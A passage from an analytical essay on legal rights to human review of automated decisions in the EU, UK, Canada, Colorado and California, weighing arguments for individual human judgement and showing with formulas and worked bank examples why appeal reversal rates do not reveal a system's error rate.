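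A user who remains dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform must engage with the process in good faith but does not have to accept the result. Small companies are exempt from both procedures.

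None of this requires a platform to repair the classifier that removed the post. But at least once a year, the platform must publish how many complaints it received, how many decisions it reversed and how long it typically took, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. It must also report how often it carried out the outside bodies' decisions. A bank has no comparable duty under Article 22, so outsiders cannot find out whether its officers overturn 5% of challenged refusals or 50%. The platform's published counts, like the ten reversals in the loan example, do not show why decisions were reversed.

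The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their systems, including those for moderating content, create systemic risks to matters such as freedom of expression. They must also take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, and the Act lists adapting their algorithms as one such measure. A pattern of successful complaints would be good evidence that a platform had neglected this duty. But the duty depends on the size of the service and the seriousness of the risk, so a single successful complaint does not trigger it.

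### The AI Act's duties and their postponement

The AI Act contains stronger duties to repair systems than any other law in the table, but a weaker right for the individual. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, the supplier must collect information on the system's performance throughout its life, and correct, withdraw or disable the system if it does not conform to the Act. The organisation using the system must monitor it, assign trained people with authority to oversee it, and stop using it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires a design that lets those overseers disregard or reverse an output and makes them aware of automation bias.

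Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not entitle her to a new decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for solely automated decisions it adds little to the explanation that the CJEU recognised in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It is more useful to someone refused a loan by an officer who had a score in front of him, because Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover her.

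The bank might still tell the supplier what it learned from a successful challenge. But the Act doesn't specifically mention reversed decisions as something to pass on, and a scoring system can meet every technical requirement while misjudging people who have lived abroad.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose requirements the regulation delayed, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation also delayed the rules for classifying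 a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under the AI Act until December 2027.

### Scheduled monitoring in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also separates the individual's remedy from the upkeep of the system. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative policy for federal departments, issues the directive, which binds those departments but not banks or other private companies. A department must tell people what recourse they have against an automated decision, but the directive creates no new appeal, so the reviewer and the deadline depend on the benefit, permit or visa in question.

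Before using a system, the department rates its likely impact on a scale of four levels. A human must make the final decision at the top two levels, while the system may decide by itself at the lower two. At every level, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule to catch unintended results and check that the system complies with the law. It must also publish information on how well the system is working.

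This kind of monitoring could reveal a faulty rule even if nobody had appealed, but officials who looked only at processing times and totals could miss a rule that appeals would have exposed. The directive requires the monitoring but doesn't require repairs when decisions are overturned. Because the directive is a policy instrument and not a statute, the government itself is mainly responsible for enforcing it.

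### The UK's advice on frequent reversals

The UK's draft guidance connects reviews to the system more directly than the Canadian directive does, but only as advice. The ICO writes that organisations "should" monitor and analyse the outcomes of human reviews, because regular changes to decisions may reveal problems in the system that the organisation "may need to resolve". *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the regulator uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. The draft guidance uses "must" for responding to a request within a month.

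A British bank that reversed half of all challenged refusals and never investigated why would therefore be ignoring good practice, but not necessarily breaching Article 22C. It might still be breaching the general duties to process data fairly and accurately, and a regulator could treat its failure to investigate as evidence of that breach. The draft gives no figure for "regularly". That is sensible, because few people appeal and their reasons vary widely, but it leaves a cautious compliance officer with little guidance.

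The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May but had not published the final version by mid-November. It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, for which it was still collecting evidence in November. Rijo notes that the regulator takes such a code into account when it enforces the law. If the sentence about reversals moved into the code, organisations would find it harder to justify ignoring that advice.

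### Colorado replaces system duties with individual rights

Colorado's legislature dropped most of the duties about systems and kept the individual's right to a review. The state's first AI act, which passed in 2024 but never took effect, would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Its 2026 replacement drops both requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the old obligations "burdensome", with some justification, since a company has to pay for an impact assessment whether or not its system harms anyone, but pays for a review only when somebody asks for one. The change saves companies money but reduces protection for people who are harmed and do not ask for a review.

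Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" an important decision, so a person may have rights even if a human made the final choice. After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can then request a human review, but only to the extent "commercially reasonable". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

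If the returning applicant lived in Denver, her remedy would depend on what had gone wrong. She could have a stranger's default removed from her file, because the law lets people correct inaccurate data. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that this right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores, so she would need the human review to challenge a low score calculated from accurate records. The company must keep its records for at least three years. This is a much lighter duty than analysing them, but it would let an investigator look for a rule that reviewers kept overturning.

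Some crude rules may not be covered at all. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender that applied a twelve-month cut-off in a spreadsheet and had a clerk read the result could reasonably argue that the law did not apply.

Colorado's attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes Rule 6.2, which presumes that a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. Article 22 of the GDPR gives employers an incentive to add a person who merely clicks to confirm. In Colorado, adding that person would not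 help the employer, who must produce the evidence to rebut the presumption.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft of the rules because it wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied on the Chamber's behalf that such a statement does not bind anyone later. In Contestability's comment on the draft, *Making review rights usable*, the graduate researcher Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific enough to challenge. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted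 twelve, she can dispute the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wanted records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. An employer would need much the same records to work out whether a decision was reversed because the criterion was faulty or only because the reviewer was generous.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to put a violation right where that is possible.

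### California's check before dismissal

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires human involvement before a decision. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the person's work or interviews with witnesses, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker receives written notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data, but cannot sue. Public authorities enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

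The arrangement resembles the "flesh and blood" study that the European Commission had in mind for refused borrowers in 1992, and has the same advantage because the worker doesn't have to know about it or ask for it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that a separate set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, also starts on 1 January 2027. Those rules let people opt out of certain automated decisions, but a business can generally refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human with power to overturn the result.

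SB 947 restricts how an employer may use a particular output. If warehouse software wrongly counts a worker's trip to fetch a replacement scanner as idle time and a reviewer discovers the error, the employer cannot use the resulting productivity score to dismiss her. The software can still make the same error with the next worker, and the employer has to rely on the next reviewer to notice it.

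## The case for human judgement in individual cases, and the objections

Most of the laws in the table let an organisation correct one decision without changing the rule that produced it. This is a serious omission if the purpose of review is to improve systems. On an older view, the laws are not missing anything, because any general rule will misjudge somebody and the reviewer's job is to do justice to that person.

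### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, reached this view through a puzzle. People praise an equitable person, someone who doesn't insist on the letter of the law. Yet if justice is good and equity is different from justice, it is odd that equity should be good too. He concluded that equity is a kind of justice, which corrects the law where the law goes wrong because it is general.

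Aristotle argued that all law is universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is correct. Lawmakers who have to speak generally therefore go by what is true in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes mislead. He blamed neither them nor the law, since the error is "in the nature of the thing". When the general statement doesn't fit a case, someone should supply what the lawmaker "would have said had he been present" and would have put into the law if he had known. He compared such a decision to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

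The bank's designers treated a short domestic credit record as a sign of inexperience because it usually is one. They would probably have made an exception for an applicant with nine years of repaid debts abroad if they had thought of such a case. The loan officer who approves her is completing their work, and he can decide by asking what they would have said, which gives him a standard that Article 22 lacks. This standard also rules out leniency towards a sympathetic but unreliable borrower, because the designers would still have refused him if they had known everything about him. The standard is weaker when a company writes the rule, because a lender aims at profit, whereas a good lawmaker aims at justice. The bank's designers might have replied that returning residents are too few to be worth making an exception for.

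Aristotle's formula also suggests a way to improve the rule. If the designers would have written the exception into the rule had they known of it, they can add it once the officer tells them. Aristotle accepted, though, that some matters cannot be covered by a law and need a decree on the particular facts. A misfit case may therefore call for a better rule if someone can state the exception in general terms, such as "count foreign credit records", or for a one-off decision if nobody can.

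### From equity to a human reviewer

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that whoever corrects the rule must be human, which Aristotle never had to argue. He starts from "individual justice", the notion that each case needs assessing on its own merits, "without comparison to or generalization from previous cases", and holds that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A credit score, however accurate, cannot deliver individual justice in this sense because it generalises from previous cases.

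Combined with Aristotle's account, this gives an argument for human review with four premises:

1. Any general rule, even a good one correctly applied, gives the wrong result in some cases.
2. A person in such a case has a claim to a decision that fits her circumstances.
3. Recognising her case takes an examination of its particular facts, including facts that the rule ignores.
4. Only a human being can carry out that examination properly.

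If all four claims are true, she should be able to put her case to a human with the power to change the decision. Hardly anyone denies that general rules sometimes give the wrong result, but critics have disputed every later step of the argument.

### Adding the missing fact to the model

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) finds no general justification for a right to a human decision when a government uses machine learning to distribute benefits and burdens. He argues that if a model leaves out a relevant fact, the proper response is to improve the training data or add that fact as a feature. Correcting cases one at a time, which he calls a "retail" response, may delay the repair.

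He is right about the returning residents, since the bank can add foreign credit records. His answer is less convincing for the man whose income fell because he spent a year caring for a parent. The bank could add a question about career breaks, but it would then need to know whether the man has gone back to work, whether the parent still needs him and whether a sibling could take over next time. An officer can phone him and ask these things. Adding them to the model makes the rule longer but still general, and makes the categories smaller, until each has too few past borrowers for the model to learn from. Better models will reduce the number of misfit cases, but probably not to zero.

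Huq's second objection concerns rules that deliberately ignore most facts. Whoever sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, rather than telling people to drive reasonably, decides in advance that a driver's explanation will not count. Many benefits have similarly fixed conditions, and a reviewer who must apply them cannot take a claimant's unusual circumstances into account. This limits what human review can achieve. Aristotle would reply that lawmakers have not decided to exclude a fact they never thought of.

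The claim that only a human can examine the facts properly has also become harder to defend. Automated systems once accepted only a fixed list of inputs, but a language model can read a letter about a career break and the bank statements attached to it. Defenders of human review therefore can't rely on a machine's inability to take in unexpected information, and need another reason to prefer a person.

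### Dignity and being heard

One argument for human judgement in individual cases is that people should not have to submit to an authority that cannot reason with them. Lazcoz and de Hert connect Article 22 with the fear of dehumanisation in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero is arrested and never gets a reasoned answer. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the Fordham Law Review, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automation favours facts that are easy to quantify and so changes the decision itself. For instance, a platform that scores couriers on punctuality may end up judging whether they arrive on time instead of whether they do the job well.

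Huq accepts part of this. He would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element, or for those where the thing to be predicted can't be measured, such as a teacher's contribution to her pupils. So although he and Binns reach different conclusions, they disagree mainly about predictions such as whether a borrower will repay.

Huq finds the argument from dignity much less convincing. A human official may rank a claimant in seconds, take a dislike to her, or make her reveal her failings to someone with power over her. People on welfare, who already face stigma, might find an impersonal system less humiliating, just as some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Huq suspects the demand for a human may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" that the next generation may not share.

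These are good objections to compulsory human involvement, but they are weaker against human review on request, because a claimant who would rather not explain herself to an official doesn't have to ask for it. A better objection to a right based on dignity is that it burdens other people by slowing decisions or leaving fewer staff elsewhere.

Being heard may also have practical benefits. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who get a fair hearing from officials are more likely to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that others have recently challenged the evidence. Even if the effect is real, it is a problematic argument for review, because a hearing that makes a bank's rejected applicants feel better without correcting any mistakes helps the bank more than it helps them.

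### Predicting what someone will do and blaming her for what she did

Much of the writing on the right to be treated as an individual comes from criminal justice, where courts use scores to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the law's traditional effort to evaluate each person individually with predictions justified by data about whole populations. Some tools count parental neglect or experience of domestic violence towards a higher score. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, argues that this may amount to treating people as predestined to commit crimes. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that punishing people based on a prediction violates their right to be treated as individuals, however fair or accurate the prediction is.

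Huq offers a way to decide how far this reasoning extends. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably believe, while out, that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen reasonably believes the same, but only the friend's belief depends on what is on the screen. The owner would believe it was blue whatever its colour. Evidence like the owner's is acceptable for predictions, and governments rely on it when they require seat belts, but it is much worse for assigning blame. If an agency accuses a woman of fraud because nine in ten people with her spending pattern commit it, she would have faced the same accusation had she been honest, so the penalty gives her no reason to be honest.

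Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human, because most government uses of machine learning are predictive and a machine can also use evidence about an individual. But it suggests that someone whose account is suspended for fraud has a stronger claim to individual examination than someone refused a loan because of risk. The GDPR gives both people the same safeguards.

### Treating like cases alike

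Discretion allows one officer to help the returning applicant and another to refuse the next. Huq gives the example of American sentencing from 2005, when the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm, as binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

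Defenders of discretion can answer that people whom a rule treats alike may differ in ways that matter. *What's Wrong with Sentencing Equality?*, a response to Bierschbach and Bibas, makes this point about criminal cases that are legally identical but differ in blameworthiness. The bank's system treats the returning applicant the same as a teenager with eight months of records, which is hardly fair. This answer explains why officers should be able to distinguish between applicants, but it does not excuse two officers who reach opposite results for two returning residents with the same history. The racial disparities are also hard to attribute to finer moral judgement.

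Review on request creates inequality even before an officer considers a case, because only some people ask for it. Three of the 40 returning residents asked for a review and got their loans, while the other 37, who were equally creditworthy, did neither. Binns argues more generally that individual justice becomes unequal when only some people receive human judgement.

The officer could reduce the inconsistency by writing down why he approved the first applicant, so that his colleagues decide similar cases the same way. After a few such notes the bank would have a new rule, which it might as well build into the system. That would be fairer to the 37, but it would no longer be individual justice as Binns defines it, because the officers would be deciding new cases by comparison with old ones.

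### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tests his argument on a hard case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that she should have had a right to that kind of human review.

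Huq replies by imagining an Elizabeth Taylor, whom the system has refused correctly and who appeals anyway. A reviewer cannot always tell the two apart. Suppose a bank's officer overturns 80% of the wrong refusals that come before him and also 20% of the right ones. If 40 of 100 appeals come from people whom the bank wrongly refused, he corrects 32 errors and creates 12, a net gain of 20. If only ten do, he corrects eight and creates 18, and the bank makes ten more mistakes than it would have made without him. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

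*wh* > (1 − *w*)*f*,

where *w* is the share of appeals that come from wrongly refused people, *h* is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer overturns, and *f* is the share of right refusals that he overturns. For this officer, the break-even point is one wrongly refused person in every five who appeal.

Experiments can measure a reviewer's skill, but the results of human review also depend on who appeals. Huq expects wealth, education and class to predict appeals better than the merits of the case do. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, he gives the example of rich parents who get their children's correctly low grades raised. Mistaken reversals also harm other people, such as a needy family that might otherwise have received the money awarded.

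He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards of performance. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Audits and tests would check the system as a whole. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* is sympathetic, describing the goal as better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and suggesting that the public's preference for humans may fade.

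The proposal would help people who never complain, but it has at least three problems. The narrowest is that a well-calibrated score can still be wrong for some groups. In the usual statistical sense, a system is calibrated if, for example, about 29% of the people it gives a 29% risk of default do default. Suppose 100 applicants have short domestic records, and 20 of them have returned from abroad. One of those 20 would default, as would 28 of the other 80. A score of 29% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, although the true rate is 5% for the returning residents and 35% for the rest. Huq means more by calibration, but an auditor who doesn't know that returning residents differ will have no reason to check them separately.

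Individuals would also find the right hard to use. Catherine Taylor could show that the check had confused her records, but to show that the whole system was badly calibrated, she would need data about thousands of other people. CK spent years in the Austrian courts just trying to learn how one agency had scored her. Regulators could investigate whole systems, but then the right would depend on their priorities.

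The deepest problem is what an organisation owes someone it has misjudged. Huq argues that an error alone does not wrong that person, because criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and so accept that some innocent people will go to prison. He asks instead whether the system that classified the person was flawed. But the same courts let convicted people appeal, so a society can accept that its procedures will sometimes fail and still let the people they fail have their cases reviewed.

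### How human review can protect a bad system

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people generally cannot do the supervising these policies expect of them. He argues that human oversight therefore makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.

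Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court still allowed judges to consult the scores as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, since there is no reason to use the scores unless they can alter a sentence, and if they can, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness.

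The clearest example of blame-shifting comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and disciplined them, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of human overseers, whose failures often have causes outside their control.

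Most of Green's evidence concerns human involvement before a decision. He discusses human review after a decision more briefly, and objects that it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. But his point about legitimacy applies especially to review, because in both the EU and the UK the promise of human review is part of what makes a bank's automated refusals lawful.

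It is harder to establish whether people would scrutinise these systems more without the promise of human oversight. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend a tool, but not that they would have given up the tool without it. Some might have used it with no safeguard at all. Green does not want to abolish human oversight. He would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then to win approval from the public or an elected body. If a system ignores something that a decision must take into account, the agency should change the system or stop using it.

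Lazcoz and de Hert also want to shift the burden to the organisation, but within the GDPR. They find that the European Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 Directive gave human intervention two purposes. One is to protect people from losing control over decisions about them. The other, which they consider more important, is to stop controllers from losing control over their own decisions. They would therefore treat human intervention less as an individual's entitlement and more as part of the controller's duty to show that it complies with the law. The main instrument would be the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. A bank would use it to show that its reviewers can affect decisions, both before it introduces them and for as long as the system runs. This would protect people who never ask for a review, but the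 bank would be assessing itself, and Lazcoz and de Hert concede that such assessments have limitations.

### The jobs a human can do

Some of these arguments don't address each other because they concern different roles for the human. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

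They distinguish nine roles. A human may correct the system, keep it resilient, justify its decisions, protect people's dignity, be accountable, stand in for another human, slow the process down, help people deal with the system, or simply be a "warm body". Correction includes catching errors, countering bias and adjusting to the situation, and the returning applicant needs the last of these.

Adjusting decisions and protecting the applicant's dignity require different arrangements. An officer who adjusts decisions needs new evidence and the authority to depart from the score, but could work from the file without speaking to the applicant. An officer who protects her dignity has to listen to her, and may do that well while upholding the refusal. A reversal rate of zero would be alarming if the officer's role is to adjust decisions, but might be acceptable if it is to protect dignity. Article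 22 requires "human intervention" but doesn't specify which role the bank's officer should fill.

Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust machines, and they take no side on whether a human or an algorithm should decide. They want lawmakers to state what purpose the human serves and then regulate the people, the technology and the organisation together, as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors.

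### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of individual correction have no reason to oppose repairs to the system. If the bank's software skips closed accounts, they would want it fixed, as would Huq and Green. Huq also allows that individual reviews may help a system's designers diagnose wider problems.

One remaining disagreement is about whether correcting individual cases helps organisations fix their systems in practice. Huq expects such corrections to keep a bad system going, because they take up time and money that could go into testing the system as a whole. But they could also reveal the system's faults. A bank that had never met the returning applicant might never have learned that its rule misjudged her. Evidence is needed to show which happens more often, and the answer may differ between a bank that records its officers' reasons and one that doesn't.

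The other disagreement is moral, and better evidence would not end it. Suppose a bank can pay for either reviews, which would correct six wrongful refusals a month, or audits, which would prevent ten. Huq would choose the audits. A defender of individual justice could agree that audits would spare more people and still object, because the six have come forward with evidence that the bank is wrong about them, and the bank would not read it.

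## What successful appeals can reveal about a system

An organisation can use individual corrections to repair its system only if it can learn something from them. The reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that the organisation overturns, does not by itself show how often the system is wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those it refused. A bank that overturns 80% of the refusals that customers challenge may still have been right in most of its refusals, and it is not necessarily a worse lender than a bank that overturns 20%.

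### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, meaning that a fully informed officer pursuing the bank's own aims would have granted the loan. This definition includes misfit cases. Wrongly refused people appeal at a rate *a*₁, and rightly refused people appeal at a rate *a*₀. The reviewer overturns a share *r*₁ of the wrong refusals that reach him and a share *r*₀ of the right ones.

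Out of all refusals, a share *e*·*a*₁ are both wrong and challenged, and a share (1 − *e*)·*a*₀ are both right and challenged. Together they make up the appeal rate, *A*:

*A* = *e*·*a*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*a*₀

Multiplying each part by the reviewer's chance of overturning it gives the reversals. Dividing the reversals by the appeals gives the reversal rate, *R*:

*R* = (*e*·*a*₁·*r*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*a*₀·*r*₀) / (*e*·*a*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*a*₀)

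Only *e* in this formula measures how often the system is wrong. The other four quantities depend on who complains and what reviewers do, so a good system and a bad one can have the same reversal rate. Suppose two banks each refuse 1,000 people and have perfect reviewers, who overturn every wrong refusal they see and no correct ones (*r*₁ = 1 and *r*₀ = 0).

| | Careful bank | Careless bank |
|---|---|---|
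| Wrong refusals | 100 (*e* = 0.10) | 500 (*e* = 0.50) |
| Appeals from wrongly refused people | 36 (*a*₁ = 0.36) | 40 (*a*₁ = 0.08) |
| Appeals from rightly refused people | 9 (*a*₀ = 0.01) | 10 (*a*₀ = 0.02) |
| Reversals | 36 of 45 | 40 of 50 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 64 (6.4%) | 460 (46%) |

An outsider would see almost the same appeal rate at both banks (4.5% and 5%) and the same reversal rate, even though one in ten of the careful bank's refusals was wrong, compared with one in two at the careless bank. The careless bank looks no worse because so few of the people it wrongly refused appealed. Its letters may have been vague, or its appeal form hard to find.

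### Who appeals

American immigration courts show how this can happen. *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (Hausman, 2016) examined immigration judges' decisions using an internal government database of over two million cases. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but the appeal board was no more likely to reverse their decisions, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). The harsher judges also worked faster, so the people before them had less time to find a lawyer and raise the money to pay for one. People without lawyers rarely appeal.

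This doesn't prove that the harsher judges made more mistakes, since a high deportation rate is not an error rate either. But it means decision-makers can unintentionally influence *a*₁, the rate of appeal among the people they wrong. Among other reforms, Hausman suggested that the board review a random selection of judges' decisions about whether to allow more time.

Sometimes almost nobody appeals. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred Americans who had been denied welfare. Only two knew enough about the hearing process to use it. To appeal, people also have to realise that something has gone wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) imagines a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually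 replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Someone who examined the lender's appeal records would find nothing unusual.

### What reviewers do with an appeal

Reviewers who miss errors lower the reversal rate. If the careless bank's reviewers recognised only one in four wrong refusals, they would overturn ten of the 50 appeals. The bank could then report a reversal rate of only 20%, even though half its refusals were wrong.

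Finding an error may take more work than confirming a decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals at an e-commerce company, 19 of which reviewers had granted. The reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the successful cases and 2.0 in the others. The sample is tiny, and reviewers may document their work more fully when they disagree with an earlier decision. Still, if a bank allows its officers only five minutes per file, a low reversal rate is weak evidence that the original decisions were correct.

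Reviewers can also overturn decisions that were not wrong. In *How Much of What Quality?* (1980), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw discussed American disability benefits, where federal courts were reversing or sending back nearly half of the denials that claimants appealed to them. Disability is a matter of degree, but the decision is yes or no, and Mashaw thought that most claims reaching a hearing were close ones, such as that of a 55-year-old semi-skilled worker with high blood pressure and chronic back trouble. He accepted that a neutral observer might still think the system "wildly out of control". If either answer is defensible, though, a reversal may only mean that the second decision-maker saw the case differently.

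A bank can learn more from successful appeals by checking how far below the cut-off each applicant scored. If officers mostly overturn refusals that missed by a few points, they may just be settling close cases. An applicant who scored very badly but turns out to be an excellent credit risk is better evidence that the system has overlooked something.

Training a model on past reversals would not remove these problems. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) distinguishes between predicting whether a denial deserves to be overturned and predicting whether it would be overturned on appeal. The models it describes make the second kind of prediction and, by the paper's own account, therefore encode historical bias. If a bank trained its scoring system this way, the system would reproduce the habits of the bank's reviewers.

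### What outsiders can infer from two published rates

Suppose a regulator knows only a bank's appeal rate and reversal rate, and is willing to assume that its reviewers are always right. Every reversal then represents a wrong refusal, so the share of wrong refusals is at least *AR*. Every refusal that the reviewers uphold is a right one, and these make up *A*(1 − *R*) of the total. The regulator knows nothing about the refusals that nobody challenged, which might all be right or all be wrong. This gives

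*AR* ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − *A*(1 − *R*)

The careful bank's error rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 99.1%, and the careless bank's from 4% to 99%. The gap between the limits is always 1 − *A*, the share of refusals that nobody challenged, so a different reversal rate would shift both limits without narrowing the gap.

The regulator can lower the upper limit on the error rate by assuming that wrongly refused people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly refused people. The error rate then cannot exceed the reversal rate, so each bank is wrong in at most 80% of its refusals. The assumption is reasonable when people can tell that a decision was wrong. It is riskier when appeals depend on money and confidence, as Huq expects, or when wrongly refused people are the least able to complain.

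If reviewers make mistakes, even the lower limit can be wrong. The hypothetical officer who overturns 20% of correct refusals would produce a 20% reversal rate at a bank whose system never made an error.

### Random audits

A regulator can narrow the range much more effectively by examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If a share *u* of these are wrong, then

*e* = *AR* + (1 − *A*)*u*

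An auditor could not tell the two banks apart from their appeal statistics, but could do so by checking 200 unchallenged refusals from each. The auditor would expect to find about 13 wrong refusals at the careful bank and 97 at the careless one. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% confidence level, the error rate would be roughly 7% to 14% at the careful bank and 44% to 57% at the careless one.

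The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a wrong refusal. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) mentions two ways to estimate how often a system errs, by reviewing a set of cases more intensively or by checking later whether decisions turned out to be right. The second method doesn't work for refused loans, because nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same difficulty with bail, where courts learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge has released them. The paper warns that training a model only on the people it accepted can be inappropriate.

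The auditor therefore has to review the files more intensively. To find misfit cases, she also has to contact a sample of refused applicants and ask what the bank missed. Alternatively, the bank could lend to a few refused applicants chosen at random and see who repays, which would be expensive but would not depend on anyone's judgement.

Mashaw concluded in 1980 that an agency trying to improve accuracy could sensibly concentrate on clear errors. He calculated that an average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost under $500 to decide, so on simple arithmetic a one-point gain in accuracy would justify spending 60% more on administration. He rejected this reasoning because a benefit moves money from taxpayers to claimants without destroying it. He considered instead the harm from a wrong decision, which is small in borderline cases and great when the agency turns away someone who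 plainly cannot work.

### Errors in the person's favour

Borrowers don't appeal when a bank approves a loan it should have refused, and people rarely appeal when they are wrongly granted benefits. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes the Appeals Council, which reviews disability decisions within the US Social Security Administration. The Council receives few appeals against favourable decisions, and these usually argue that the judge granted the claim for the wrong medical condition. To check whether judges have been too generous, the Council has to use its power to review cases that nobody has appealed.

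An organisation that learned only from successful appeals would learn only reasons to approve applications. Each reason might be sound, but the organisation would never see the cases that gave it reasons to refuse, and its rules could become steadily looser. A bank has some protection because, besides learning from appeals about some of the loans it should have granted, it can learn from defaults about loans it should have refused. A benefits agency has no equivalent of a default, so it needs to audit approved claims as well as refused ones.

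### Finding a pattern without knowing the error rate

Appeals can help a bank decide where to look for errors, even if they cannot be used to work out how many decisions are wrong. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether any group makes up a larger share of complaints than of the people who deal with the system. In the loan example, returning residents make up 4% of refused applicants (40 of 1,000) but 15% of those who appealed (three of 20), so they are overrepresented by a factor of 3.75.

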